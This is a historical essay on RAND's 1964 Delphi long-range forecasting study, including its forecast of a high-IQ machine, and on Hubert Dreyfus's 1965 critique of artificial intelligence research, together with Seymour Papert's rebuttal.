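# RAND's early AI papers: the 1964 Delphi forecast and Dreyfus's "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence"

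## How did RAND come to publish both papers?

In the mid-1960s the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in Santa Monica, California, issued two papers with opposite conclusions about the future of machine intelligence. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) asked panels of specialists when various developments would arrive, and the automation panel expected a machine that could score above 150 on an IQ test by 1990. Fifteen months later, in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) argued that research on intelligent machines had stalled and that nobody would manage to program a digital computer for large areas of intelligent behaviour. The field was less than ten years old. Researchers had launched it under the name "artificial intelligence" at a conference at Dartmouth College in 1956.

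The Army's air arm, soon to become the US Air Force, set up RAND right after the Second World War because its generals wanted to keep the scientists who had worked with them. Johnson, who recounts this in *A Litany of Horrors*, is a critic of RAND, but this part of the story is standard. RAND began inside the Douglas Aircraft Company, became an independent nonprofit in 1948, and still got most of its money from the Air Force in the early 1960s.

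Much of RAND's work concerned weapons and policies that would take a decade or more to arrive. Gordon and Helmer gave this as a reason for their study: RAND's recommendations depended on assumptions about the distant future, so it made sense to examine them. They thought planners could usually do fairly well over the next five or ten years by extending current trends. Further out, planners would have to rely more on intuition, as governments already did when they planned schools, bought weapon systems or explored space. They found a "near-vacuum" of tested techniques for looking ten to fifty years ahead.

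Both papers belong to the P-series, which RAND reproduced "as a courtesy to members of its staff". Both carry a notice that the opinions are the authors' and do not reflect those of RAND or "any of its governmental or private research sponsors". RAND published its formal results in other series, such as its Research Memoranda. The two papers are numbered P-2982 and P-3244, so if RAND numbered its papers in order, about 260 others appeared between them. The series was busy and fairly open, and RAND could publish two contradictory papers in it without taking a side.

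### Asking experts for dates

Gordon and Helmer's survey grew out of work that RAND researchers began in about 1948 on ways to get a usable judgment from a group of experts without having them meet. They developed the Delphi method, named after the Greek oracle. The organisers send each expert a questionnaire, and the experts answer separately, without knowing who gave which answer. The organisers then send back a summary of the answers, often with the reasons people gave for disagreeing, and everyone may revise their answers. The process repeats for several rounds.

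Gordon and Helmer explained that they used questionnaires instead of a meeting because in open discussion a persuasive speaker can win support for a weak argument, people hate to abandon an opinion they have stated in public, and a visible majority sways others. Questionnaires reduce these pressures but still let the experts learn from one another. An expert who reads someone else's reasons may notice a consideration he had overlooked or dismissed too quickly.

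Norman Dalkey and Helmer tried the Delphi method in the early 1950s, though they did not publish the experiment until 1963. Seven experts estimated, from the viewpoint of a Soviet planner, how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions production by a set amount. Their answers started far apart and drew much closer over five questionnaires. The trial showed that Delphi can produce agreement, but not whether the agreed answer is accurate, because the estimate could not be checked against events.

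When experts forecast a date, the summary of their answers is usually a median and two quartiles. Each expert gives the year by which he thinks the event has an even chance of having happened. The median is the middle answer when the years are listed in order. A quarter of the answers fall before the lower quartile and a quarter fall after the upper quartile, so the middle half lie between them. The distance between the quartiles is a rough measure of how much the experts disagree.

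One of Gordon and Helmer's examples is reliable weather forecasting, for which an early round gave a median of 1975 and quartiles of 1972 and 1988. Half the panel expected it by 1975, and a quarter expected it after 1988. The range is lopsided, extending three years before the median and thirteen after it. Medians suit these forecasts better than averages because a single answer of "in 500 years" would barely change the median but would move an average far into the future, and an answer of "never" would make an average impossible to compute.

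Olaf Helmer was a German-born mathematician and logician on RAND's staff. In 1959 he and the philosopher Nicholas Rescher had defended the use of expert judgment in what they called the inexact sciences, where no theory is strong enough to yield predictions by itself. T. J. Gordon, an aerospace engineer, was a consultant to RAND. In defense of their survey, Helmer and Gordon argued that people would go on making long-range plans by intuition until somebody had a proper theory of social and technical change, so even a slight improvement on casual guessing would be worth having.

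### Programs that search

Meanwhile, RAND had become one of the places where people wrote the programs that such forecasts were about. The central figures were Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw, both RAND employees, and Herbert Simon, a consultant from the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh. Six of the twenty chapters in the first published book on artificial intelligence had already appeared as RAND reports, according to *RAND and the Information Evolution* (Ware, 2008), a history from inside RAND's computer department. The three men could use JOHNNIAC, a computer that RAND had built for itself and ran from 1953 to 1966.

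Newell and Simon both came to computing from other fields. Newell told Norberg (1991), in *Allen Newell Interview*, that he became involved with computers through an interest in how organisations work. Simon studied how people make decisions. By 1954 he thought that the best way to understand human problem-solving was to simulate it on a machine, according to *Herbert Simon*, a chapter in the memoir of the writer Pamela McCorduck, who knew both men. This seemed feasible because computers were not limited to arithmetic. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (Hubert and his brother Stuart) later wrote that Newell and Simon had concluded by 1955 that strings of bits could represent features of the real world as well as numbers.

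A computer that handles symbols can try to solve a problem by searching through possible steps, but there may be too many to check. In chess, a typical position offers about thirty legal moves, and each allows about thirty replies, which makes 900 lines of play after one move by each side. There are 810,000 after two moves each and more than 700 million after three, too many for any machine of the 1950s to examine. In heuristic search, the program uses rules of thumb, or heuristics, to skip unpromising steps. These rules can be wrong, so the program may discard the move it needed.

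The group's earliest program of this kind, the Logic Theorist, proved theorems in formal logic by working backwards. Given a statement to prove, it looked for an axiom or a known theorem from which the statement would follow, and treated whatever was still missing as a new statement to prove. Graduate students at Carnegie acted the program out with cards at the end of 1955, according to Skinner's *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980* (2012). On a computer, it later proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's derivation of mathematics from logic. Dreyfus gives these figures and adds that a program by the logician Hao Wang proved all 52 in less than five minutes without any heuristics. So heuristics were not the only way to prove these theorems, or the best one. But Newell, Shaw and Simon also cared about heuristics because they thought people use them to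 solve problems too.

That second interest, cognitive simulation, means writing programs that are meant to follow the same steps as a human thinker. It shaped the group's next big program, the General Problem Solver. This program compared the present situation with the goal, picked a difference between them and looked for an action that would reduce it. If the action was not yet possible, making it possible became a new goal. This method, called means-ends analysis, could solve puzzles like missionaries and cannibals, in which a small boat must carry both groups across a river without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. Newell and Simon then compared the program's trace with the record of a person working on a problem and found that the two matched to some extent. In 1961 they called the program "a rather good first approximation" to a theory of certain kinds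 of thinking.

Chess went less well. Newell had surveyed the problem in 1955 and written that the mechanisms he proposed were so complicated that nobody could predict whether they would work. Shaw reportedly counted how to represent the board and pieces among the hardest decisions in the project. The program the three described in 1958 used a few goals, such as control of the centre, to pick candidate moves, so it did not have to consider every legal move. They admitted they had not finished debugging it. In October 1960 a ten-year-old beginner beat it in 35 moves. Dreyfus later found only a few recorded games, in which it played legally but badly.

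By then Simon had already put dates on what was coming. In a talk in November 1957 he said that the world now contained "machines that think, that learn and that create", and that the range of problems they could handle would, in the foreseeable future, match that of the human mind. He made four predictions, which Dreyfus quotes near the start of his paper. Within ten years, Simon said:

1. A digital computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules kept it out.
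2. A digital computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A digital computer would write music in which critics found considerable aesthetic value.
4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of such programs.

The deadline for all four forecasts was therefore November 1967. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon repeated the forecasts about the theorem and the music, and added that the extra problem-solving power would require "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs. The forecasters set these dates by extrapolating from their own work, with no panel to disagree with them.

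### Dreyfus comes to Santa Monica

Hubert Dreyfus was a young assistant professor at MIT who taught philosophical theories of knowledge and perception. Brey (2001) writes in *Hubert Dreyfus* that Dreyfus's students told him the computer had made those theories obsolete, because Marvin Minsky's group, also at MIT, was on its way to building a machine that could know and perceive. Dreyfus discussed this with his brother Stuart, who worked with computers at RAND. Stuart had been a programmer on JOHNNIAC, according to Social Thought Radio's *The Widely Touted Idea of Artificial Intelligence in Computers Is a Misconception*, and had written a book with the mathematician Richard Bellman on dynamic programming, a technique for finding the best sequence of decisions.

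Hubert got a consultancy at RAND through Stuart. Paul Armer, the head of RAND's computer science department, hired Hubert. Armer's side of the story comes from an encyclopedia article, *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, which is a secondhand source and deserves some caution. According to it, Armer believed he was getting an impartial critic, didn't know about an earlier publication by Dreyfus, and was taken aback to receive an attack on the foundations of the field.

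He could have found out, because Dreyfus had begun his campaign against artificial intelligence in 1962, two years before speaking at RAND, according to McCorduck (2019) in *This Could Be Important*. She had interviewed Dreyfus in July 1976 for *Machines Who Think*, her history of the field. She was a friend of Newell and Simon and had little patience with Dreyfus's arguments, so her portrait of him is far from neutral, but her date fits the detail about an earlier publication.

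Short retellings disagree about what RAND hired Dreyfus to do. Brey says he came to evaluate RAND's "new AI program", headed by Newell and Simon. It seems that the program was neither new nor headed by them. The Logic Theorist was more than eight years old by the summer of 1964, and Ware lists both Newell and Simon as RAND consultants in the 1960s. Dreyfus would then have been a consultant criticising the work of two other consultants, much of which they had done at RAND in the previous decade.

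According to Brey, Dreyfus wrote "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence" in 1964 and RAND released it a year later. In a note on the first page, Dreyfus traces the paper to an informal talk at RAND in August 1964, sixteen months before the cover date of December 1965. Resistance inside RAND doesn't explain the whole delay, because Dreyfus was evidently still writing or revising in 1965. He jokes in the text that the computer's world chess championship is only two years away, and Simon's deadline for it was November 1967.

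According to Brey, Newell and Simon criticised Dreyfus's paper vigorously, and RAND published it over their objections. Armer himself held the paper back for a time, according to the encyclopedia article. The two accounts are compatible, but neither establishes that Armer delayed publication because Newell and Simon complained. He eventually decided that an unwelcome conclusion was "no reason not to publish it". In the acknowledgments, Dreyfus thanked four people, including his brother, but did not thank Armer.

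According to the same article, the paper soon became a best seller. The article mistakenly calls it a RAND Memo. RAND would have issued a Research Memorandum as its own research, but it issued P-3244 as one consultant's opinion, under the same disclaimer as Gordon and Helmer's survey.

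## How did the 1964 Delphi study work, and what did it forecast?

Gordon and Helmer set up six panels of experts, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Of these, 35 worked for RAND, seven were RAND consultants and 40 had no connection with it. Participants from outside RAND's staff included the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, the physicist Dennis Gabor, who had invented holography, and the mathematician Richard Hamming, known for codes that let computers correct their own errors.

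The largest groups were engineers (20), physical scientists (17), mathematicians and logicians (14), and economists (12). The breakdown has no category for people who worked on computers. The 31 outsiders who let RAND print their names do not include Newell, Simon or Minsky, though others may have taken part anonymously. So the forecasts about thinking machines came from well-informed people, but probably few of them were trying to build one.

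Each panel answered four questionnaires, about two months apart, and the organisers got 348 back. In the first round, they asked the automation panel for developments that might arrive within fifty years. In the second, they sent out a list of these, and members spread 100 percentage points over a series of periods to show when they expected each one. From this the organisers worked out the year by which each member gave a development an even chance of arriving. In the third round, they reported where the answers already agreed and asked people with unusually early or late dates to explain their reasons. In the fourth, they presented the majority's view alongside the minority's arguments and asked for dates again. They also dropped some questions and rewrote others along the way.

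### What the automation panel expected

The panel ended up with 25 developments. Gordon and Helmer charted them in order of median date but printed dates for only some. The order shows which dated items the others fell between.

| Development | Median | Quartiles |
|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control tracks all aircraft | 1974 | 1970 and 1977 |
| Automation of office work and services displaces 25% of the work force | between 1974 and 1979 | – |
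| Automatic translation with correct grammar | between 1974 and 1979 | – |
| Widespread automatic decisions by management in industrial and national planning | 1979 | 1977 and 1997 |
| Automated interpretation of medical symptoms | between 1979 and 1990 | – |
| A machine scores above 150 on standard IQ tests | 1990 | 1984 and 2000 |
| People extend their intelligence by linking their brains directly to a computer | 2010 | 1985 and 2600 |
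| International agreements use the wealth from automation to guarantee everyone an economic minimum | 2024 | 2018 and 2100 |

The science panel also forecast a link between brain and computer, with a median date of 2020, but at least a quarter of its members said it would never happen. The automation panel's list has an odd order in places, with the high-IQ machine coming before both self-driving cars on automated highways and newspapers delivered electronically and printed automatically at home.

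Almost everyone on the automation panel thought unemployment from automation would be a very serious problem. A third expected social upheavals, while the majority thought the right measures would prevent the worst. But one respondent wrote that technology and employment were unrelated and that technical change was no faster than it had been for a century.

The panel proposed ten countermeasures and rated each for effectiveness, desirability and likelihood. Creating new kinds of jobs rated highest, followed by retraining, vocational training and education for leisure. Aid to poor regions and two more years of compulsory schooling received middling ratings. Members were lukewarm about cutting the work week by a fifth, public works on the scale of the New Deal, and earlier retirement. Laws to protect household and service jobs from automation ranked last, and the panel considered them undesirable,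 unlikely and nearly useless.

The three ratings mostly rose and fell together. The panel may have trusted governments to choose well, but people also tend to think that what they want is likely. Gordon and Helmer were gloomier than the majority. They thought that only the most able people might be needed to run an automated economy, and that earning a living could become a privilege. They also suggested that services might need protection from automation, although their panel liked that measure least.

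### Rewording the question about machine intelligence

The forecast of a machine with an IQ above 150 developed from an earlier question. In the second round, the organisers asked the automation panel about "computing machines becoming the most significant intelligence on earth", and at least a quarter of the answers were "never".

For the third round they replaced this with the availability of a machine that "comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150". The median was 1995, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025. In the fourth round they added that "comprehends" referred only to behaviour, so the machine had to be able to respond to questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. The median moved to 1990 and the quartiles to 1984 and 2000.

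Gordon and Helmer offered this as an example of how removing an ambiguity can help experts agree, and said that the figures "speak for themselves". They seem to have mostly replaced a hard question with an easier one. Roughly one person in every one or two thousand scores above 150, so a score that high doesn't make someone the most significant intelligence on earth. A machine might also do well on the puzzles in an IQ test and be bad at nearly everything else. A panelist could therefore answer "never" to the first question and "1990" to the second without changing his mind.

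The organisers had also put the original wording to the science panel, so its answer provides a check. In the third round they reported its consensus as not within 50 years, if ever, which meant not before about 2013. They then left the item out of the panel's final list of 31 breakthroughs, so a reader who looked only at the main results would have found the 1990 date but not the more sceptical answer. In their sketch of the world in 2000, the forecast had become "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", which sounds much broader than passing a test.

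The narrowing between the third and fourth rounds is more likely to reflect real agreement, because the task was nearly the same. The distance between the quartiles fell from 40 years to 16. The organisers had apparently passed on a minority argument that the machine would arrive within twenty years because problems such as general pattern recognition would be solved by then, and this may have persuaded some people. But the note about behaviour also made the task easier, by making clear to anyone who doubted that machines could understand things that understanding was not required.

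### How much the panels agreed

Experts disagreed more about more distant events. For events with medians up to 2020, the distance between the quartiles was on average about equal to the distance from 1964 to the median. If the median was x years ahead, the quartiles were typically about 2x/3 and 5x/3 years ahead. For an event with a median of 2000, 36 years away, that gives quartiles of 1988 and 2024.

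This lopsided pattern is almost symmetrical when measured in ratios. The median is 1.5 times as far away as the early quartile, and the late quartile is about 1.7 times as far away as the median. People guessing at distant dates may think more in proportions, such as "half as long again", than in numbers of years.

Some panels also gave the year by which they were 90 percent confident that an event would have happened. This was typically 1.8 times as far away as the year for an even chance, and the ratio was mostly between 1.6 and 2. The median forecast for the machine with the high IQ was 1990, 26 years away in 1964, so the typical ratio would put 90 percent confidence at about 2011. The panel did not give that date, but the estimate shows that a median of 1990 could express little confidence that the machine would exist by then. The general pattern would also have put the quartiles for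 this item at about 1981 and 2007, but they were closer together.

The experts' answers moved closer together over the repeated rounds. For questions that the organisers asked more than once, the range between the quartiles typically shrank to five eighths of its original width. The automation panel converged least. Its range shrank only to 73 percent of the original width, compared with 60 to 63 percent for the science, space and weapons panels.

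Even this modest convergence is hard to interpret, because the panel's membership kept changing. The automation panel returned 10, 10, 15 and 19 questionnaires in the four rounds. Only 15 percent of its members answered all four, and 42 percent answered just one. The percentages imply four and eleven people on a panel of 26. At least nine of the 19 people who gave final dates had not answered the second questionnaire, in which the panel first gave dates. The range might therefore have narrowed because people persuaded one another, because different people were answering, or because the question had changed.

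Gordon and Helmer acknowledged much of this. They said that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous, and that they had sometimes asked for a single date for gradual developments. No panel member could be equally competent on every question, and the study had accepted answers from volunteers on other panels. They also thought they should have pressed harder for the reasons behind minority opinions and let the panel criticise them. Without that step, the median can hide a correct minority opinion. They had dropped some questions that produced wide disagreement, and said they could not tell whether more rounds would have brought agreement.

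They were less worried by one panelist's more philosophical objection, that publishing a forecast can change the outcome. Suppose announcing a probability x makes the event's actual probability f(x). If f is continuous, then f(x) = x for some x, because a continuous curve from the left side of a square to the right side has to meet the diagonal. A forecaster who announces that value will be correct even after the announcement has had its effect. They later learned that Herbert Simon had published a more detailed treatment in 1954, about election forecasts. The argument shows that an honest forecast is possible, but a panelist could still shade his answer to influence events, and they accepted that this temptation was real.

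### The method spreads, and RAND tests it

Delphi caught on quickly. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, wrote that the 1964 study had given it a very large boost, helped by a surge of interest in long-range forecasting. He guessed that well over a hundred studies were finished, under way or planned. Helmer co-founded the Institute for the Future, a research organisation devoted to such work, in 1968, according to its *Our Future History*. Gordon joined him, and the Institute lists a Delphi study of employee benefits for the chemical company DuPont among its first reports. *Study of Advanced Applications* (1971) used Delphi to forecast what people would do with data processing, and when. The handbook *The Delphi Method Techniques and Applications* has a chapter on the technique's use in corporations, including Bell Canada, and another on the future of plastics.

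Nobody could yet check most of the 1964 forecasts, so in 1968 Dalkey and his colleagues tested the method on questions that already had answers. They asked students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, to estimate figures such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. The students did not know the answers but could make informed guesses. The researchers then told them the group's median and quartiles and asked them to guess again.

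The second answers were closer together and somewhat better. Where the group's median changed, it became more accurate in 64 percent of cases and less accurate in 36 percent. The improvement seems to have come largely from less knowledgeable students changing their answers. Students who kept their first answers tended to be more accurate than those who changed them, so the group's answer usually improved when the others moved toward the middle.

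But students moved toward the median much more strongly than toward the correct answer, and Dalkey concluded that there had been "too much convergence". Close agreement in a first round is some evidence of accuracy, but agreement that appears after people have seen the group's answer is weaker evidence. The automation panel's final range of 16 years therefore makes its forecast of 1990 look more reliable than it was.

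Dalkey also tested the exchange of reasons, which Gordon and Helmer had wanted to expand. In one experiment, students who answered outside the middle half of the group's answers wrote down their reasons, and the organisers passed these on to the group. Sharing reasons did not make the answers more accurate, so one of the method's most attractive features had no experimental support. It might still help in forecasting, because reasons might matter more to specialists discussing their own field than to students guessing at telephone statistics.

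The comparison with ordinary discussion was more favourable. In one small trial, anonymous questionnaires gave the better answer to 13 of 20 questions and discussion to seven, a difference that chance could explain. Dalkey also cited an experiment by Campbell in which graduate students made short-range forecasts of 16 economic indicators. Groups using Delphi were more accurate on 13 of them, and groups using whatever method they liked were more accurate on two. The experiment tested real forecasting, but over a much shorter period than the decades the automation panel had tried to cover.

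Five years later, RAND published a far harsher verdict in Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), a report for the Air Force. Sackman called Delphi "basically an unreliable and scientifically unvalidated technique" and urged institutions, companies and governments to drop it until it had been established experimentally. He had examined about 150 Delphi studies and compared their practices with the American Psychological Association's standards for tests. Few reported how they had chosen their experts, how many had dropped out, or how large the statistical error was likely to be.

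Sackman used the 1964 study as an example, complaining that it reported only medians, quartiles and some scatterplots. In his view, a Delphi panel measured a small group's attitudes toward the future, and treating these as knowledge of future events was "strictly an act of faith". He also objected to the feedback, because people's answers are no longer independent once they know how others have answered, and a consensus may just be the result of suggestion.

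The choice of experts could do even more damage. Sackman repeated a *New Yorker* report about a Delphi study, done for the US government, on safe levels of asbestos in workplaces. All but one of the health panel's members had been paid consultants to the asbestos industry or had received research money from it. Neither anonymity nor repeated questionnaires could correct for that. Gordon and Helmer's panels had no obvious conflict of interest of this kind, but they were not a representative sample of any group, and half of the respondents were RAND staff or consultants.

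Defenders replied that Delphi was a tool for gathering opinion and should not have to meet the standards for psychological tests. They also pointed to its success with almanac questions and short-term predictions. Sackman answered that sampling and reliability matter in any research on people, and that estimating a known fact has little in common with predicting a complex event decades away. He seems right about the second point, at least for machine intelligence, where there was no record of similar forecasts to learn from. But he conceded that he had not proved most Delphi results wrong, and he had not systematically compared Delphi with other methods. Gordon and Helmer had based their own defence on that comparison, arguing that most objections to Delphi apply even more strongly to a committee or a single adviser.

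Dalkey had a mathematical argument for using a group's median. Suppose the correct date is later than the median. Everyone who gave an earlier date than the median is then further from the truth than the median is, and the same reasoning works in the other direction. So the median is always at least as close to the truth as half of the panel, and a planner who cannot tell the experts apart does at least as well using it as picking one of them at random. This supports collecting many opinions, but it does not justify the later rounds of feedback. It also does not correct a bias the whole panel shares, since the median will be too early if everyone's date is too early.

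## What did Dreyfus argue, and how did AI researchers answer?

Philosophers in the early 1960s were debating whether a robot that behaved like a person could think or fall in love. Dreyfus objected that both sides assumed such robots existed or soon would. He asked how far anyone could program a digital computer to do what children and some animals do, such as playing games, solving simple problems, reading sentences and recognising patterns.

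### Signs of stagnation

In the first part of the paper, Dreyfus described a pattern of quick early success followed by unexpected trouble. In game playing, the early success was Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which beat a former Connecticut champion, and the trouble came with chess. In 1956, a program at Los Alamos had beaten a weak player on a reduced six-by-six board. Nine years later, the only improvement Dreyfus could see was that machines could now play on a full board, though still badly. His main example was Newell, Shaw and Simon's program, which had lost to a ten-year-old.

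Problem solving had begun well with the Logic Theorist, but in 1962 Newell admitted that most of the problems of organising such programs were still at least partly unsolved. Herbert Gelernter, who had written a program that proved geometry theorems, wrongly predicted in 1960 that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years.

The most expensive failure was in translation. Anthony Oettinger of Harvard produced the first mechanical dictionary in 1954, and over the next ten years five government agencies spent about $16 million on translation research. Programs still could not use context to choose the right meaning of a word. Oettinger called the outlook "grim", and his laboratory dropped its work on Russian to study English syntax.

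Pattern recognition fits this account less well, since Dreyfus conceded that it had no easy early successes. Programs could read hand-sent Morse code and hand-printed letters, but nearly all relied on features a programmer had picked out. In 1957 one researcher expected that within two years a machine would read whole printed pages. In 1959 the best estimate was that this would take five more years, and in 1963 Oettinger could foresee only machines that read very uniform material, such as typescript.

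### What people do instead of searching

The second part of the paper explains these troubles by contrasting how people think with what programs do instead. Dreyfus began with a chess player whom Newell and Simon had recorded thinking aloud. The player notices that his opponent's rook is undefended. Then he works through a line of play in which he pushes a pawn, the bishop retreats, his queen gives check and he captures the rook. Dreyfus called this second stage "counting out" and agreed that a computer could do it, but he wanted to know how the player had noticed the rook.

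Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves estimated that a player considers far fewer than 100 positions before a move. Dreyfus took this to rule out a piece-by-piece check of the board. That doesn't quite follow, because the estimate concerns positions that might arise later, while the undefended rook is in the present one. His other argument is better. He asked why a player who had been searching unconsciously, and doing it well, would stop at the rook and continue slowly and consciously. Dreyfus thought the player had "zeroed in" through fringe consciousness, a marginal awareness of the whole board that makes one part of it look promising. Similarly, the front of a familiar house looks thicker than a facade because we are dimly aware of the rooms behind it. Machines use heuristic search in place of fringe consciousness.

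Dreyfus next contrasts trial and error with essence/accident discrimination, which means seeing what matters in a problem. In one comparison Newell and Simon made between the General Problem Solver and a person, the person realised he had applied a rule of logic too widely and went back to correct the earlier step. The program instead applied the rule again to the expression it had reached. Newell and Simon admitted that the person must have used some mechanism their program lacked. They also described a planning program that first solved a simplified version of a problem. But the programmers had already sorted its twelve operations into eight "essential" and four "inessential" ones, so in Dreyfus's view they had supplied the insight themselves.

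To illustrate ambiguity tolerance, Dreyfus borrowed an example from the translation researcher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. When a story about a boy who finds his toy box says "The box was in the pen," readers know at once that the pen is a playpen, because they know how big toy boxes and writing pens are. Bar-Hillel thought it hopeless to give a machine all the facts of this kind it might need. Dreyfus added that people stop narrowing a meaning once it is precise enough for their purpose. "Stand near me" means one distance when said to a child in a crowd and another when said to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos. He thought a program would have to list the possible meanings and eliminate all but one.

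Recognising complex patterns takes all three abilities. We can recognise an unfamiliar painting as a Cézanne because it resembles a typical one, even if no trait is common to all his paintings.

### The associationist assumption

Dreyfus traced researchers' optimism to the associationist assumption, the belief that human thinking is made up of simple, separate steps like those a digital program carries out. If that were true, programmers would only have to find the steps.

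Dreyfus thought the evidence that people think in program-like steps was circular. Newell and Simon claimed to explain one person's problem solving completely, "with five exceptions of varying degrees of seriousness". Where the program took steps the person had not reported, they assumed the person had taken them unconsciously. Dreyfus accepted this as a working hypothesis. But Newell and Simon then cited the programs as evidence that people think in such steps, when they had already assumed this to excuse the programs' gaps. I think this is one of the strongest passages in the paper.

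Another argument, from physics, was that a digital computer can do whatever a brain does, because the brain obeys physical laws and a computer can solve the equations that describe them. Dreyfus accepted that a computer could in principle simulate the brain this way, but he denied that this showed anything about how people think. A chemical solution, for example, reaches equilibrium without calculating, even though a computer simulating it would have to calculate the result step by step.

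Dreyfus also conceded that nothing so far showed that computers could not handle the same information "in their own way". Up to this point, he had removed a reason for optimism but had not proved that the goal was unattainable.

### The limits of a digital program

The third part of the paper is meant to supply that proof. Dreyfus described three difficulties:

- **An infinity of facts.** Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, jockey and past results. But the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just fought with the owner. A program that checked every possibly relevant fact would never finish, and one that left some out would sometimes miss the decisive one.
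- **Indeterminate needs.** What is essential to a problem depends on what we want, and we often find that out only while solving it. A program that planned how to solve the problem would need another program to tell it what was essential, and so on without end.
- **Circular dependence on context.** Each word's meaning depends on the other words, so a program that had to settle every meaning exactly could not settle any of them first. Even in chess, whether a piece is in "danger" depends on other threats, which in turn depend on which pieces are in danger.

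He then sorted intelligent activities into four areas.

| Area | Dreyfus's examples | Kind of program | Could it be programmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Associationistic | Memory games, mazes by trial and error, word-by-word translation | Decision tree or list search | Yes |
| II. Non-formal | Riddles, translating natural language, recognising varied and distorted patterns | None | No |
| III. Simple formal | Nim, checkers, proofs in decidable mathematics, reading a typed page | Complete procedure or limited search | Yes |
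| IV. Complex formal | Chess, go, proofs in undecidable mathematics, complex patterns in noise | Heuristic search | Only to a small extent |

Mathematics is "decidable" if a mechanical procedure can settle every question in it. Dreyfus thought researchers had mistaken their success in Areas I and III for progress toward Areas II and IV, which he considered different in kind.

Dreyfus compared AI researchers to alchemists, who had obtained quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold by similar methods. People did eventually make gold from lead, but only by working on the atomic nucleus. The comparison is a good warning against extrapolating from an early success, but it doesn't help identify which early successes lead nowhere. Dreyfus suggested that researchers should meanwhile build systems in which people and computers cooperate. He thought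 a chess player who could zero in on a promising area and have a machine count out the moves would be "a formidable opponent". In the long run, he expected intelligent machines to need some non-digital design.

### Testing the argument

The fullest reply came from the mathematician Seymour Papert, a leader of MIT's robot project. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a draft memo marked "not for distribution", attacked both the paper and two later articles by Dreyfus. It is funny, often abusive and mostly about details. The argument it attacks can be put like this:

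1. Research has stalled in the main fields of artificial intelligence.
2. People do many intelligent things without following explicit rules.
3. A digital computer can only apply explicit rules to separate, unambiguous data.
4. Therefore no digital program can do those things.
5. Therefore significant progress on them must wait for a different kind of machine.

Papert denied that research had stalled, writing that "there is no stagnation". He complained that Dreyfus had taken most of his examples from a 1963 anthology of early papers and ignored work by people who lived within ten miles of him. Daniel Bobrow's program solved algebra problems stated in English, and Thomas Evans's solved geometric analogies like those in intelligence tests. Papert also thought that the early chess programs were probably full of bugs, and that the experiments had taken less programming effort than creating a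 new programming language.

Dreyfus was right that researchers had missed their own deadlines, but a few years of small experiments on small computers are weak evidence of a permanent barrier. Papert's denial was also too sweeping, since a 1966 government report found no "immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation", and Newell and a colleague retired the General Problem Solver in 1967.

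Papert answered that we can't tell by introspection whether people think without rules. The blue sky looks continuous, although the retina is a mosaic of separate cells. Dreyfus also had evidence besides introspection, in the mismatches between people's reports of their thinking and the steps of a program called the General Problem Solver. But these mismatches showed only that the program was an incomplete account of how those people thought, and some other program might have fitted better.

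**Do computers need unambiguous data?** Papert thought Dreyfus was confusing a symbol with what it stands for. In the equations x + y = 101 and x − y = 99, "x" is a definite symbol to a program, but its value is unknown. Adding the equations gives 2x = 200, so x is 100 and y is 1, yet by Dreyfus's reasoning we would need y before we could find x, and x before we could find y. Papert made a similar point about "danger" in chess. Programmers routinely define things in terms of themselves. For example, the factorial of n is n times the factorial of n − 1, and the factorial of 0 is 1. This is harmless because each step leads closer to a case with a known answer.

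Papert had shown that mutual dependence does not by itself make a problem unsolvable. Language is much messier than a pair of equations, though, and he admitted that problems with many interdependent variables could be very hard.

I don't think it follows that no digital program can do these things, and most of the paper's conclusion depends on that step. One problem is the standard Dreyfus sets. He objects that a program betting on horses would sometimes do worse than an intelligent human, but Papert pointed out that any human would too. Most people at the track also don't know about the goldenrod.

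The deeper problem is that "rules" can mean two things. They may be rules about the task, such as "if the animal is allergic, bet on another horse", or the instructions that run the machine. Papert imagined a sealed computer sorting blocks into two piles. Observers might roughly describe how it chose but never find an exact rule stated in terms of edges and shapes, even though the computer was running a program. So even if nobody can state the rules for recognising a face or understanding a sentence, a program might do either through instructions that don't refer to facial features or parts of speech.

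Dreyfus conceded that a digital computer could, in principle, simulate a brain. The simulated brain could bet on horses and understand "The box was in the pen" without listing every relevant fact, so the three difficulties can't rule out digital computers as such. Dreyfus anticipated this argument and answered that nobody knew the brain's equations and that solving even the simplest would take far too long. This was reasonable in 1965, but it is a practical objection, and the third part of his paper was supposed to establish a limit in principle.

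A narrower version of Dreyfus's argument survives, which is that programmers would not get very far in Area II by writing down facts and rules about the world. Papert did not refute this. On family resemblances, he admitted that he couldn't show a machine doing what Dreyfus described, but argued that Dreyfus had not described it clearly enough.

Papert's replies to two specific claims about vision were stronger. Dreyfus had written that a machine could not see a drawing of a transparent cube first as facing one way and then the other. Papert said that a program by Adolfo Guzman, which separated a drawing into objects, could easily be used to do this. Dreyfus had also written that a machine would not fall for the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make equal lines look unequal, but Papert said that some programs already did.

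Whether Area IV required a different kind of machine depends on whether chess is a different kind of problem from checkers. Dreyfus had said that a checkers program could explore all possibilities "to a depth of as many as twenty moves". Papert put the average number of legal moves at seven, which gives about 80 million billion sequences of twenty moves. Examining them at a million a second would take some 2,500 years, so Samuel's checkers program must have been playing well without exhaustive search. Checkers is easier than chess, but Dreyfus had not shown that it is a different kind of problem.

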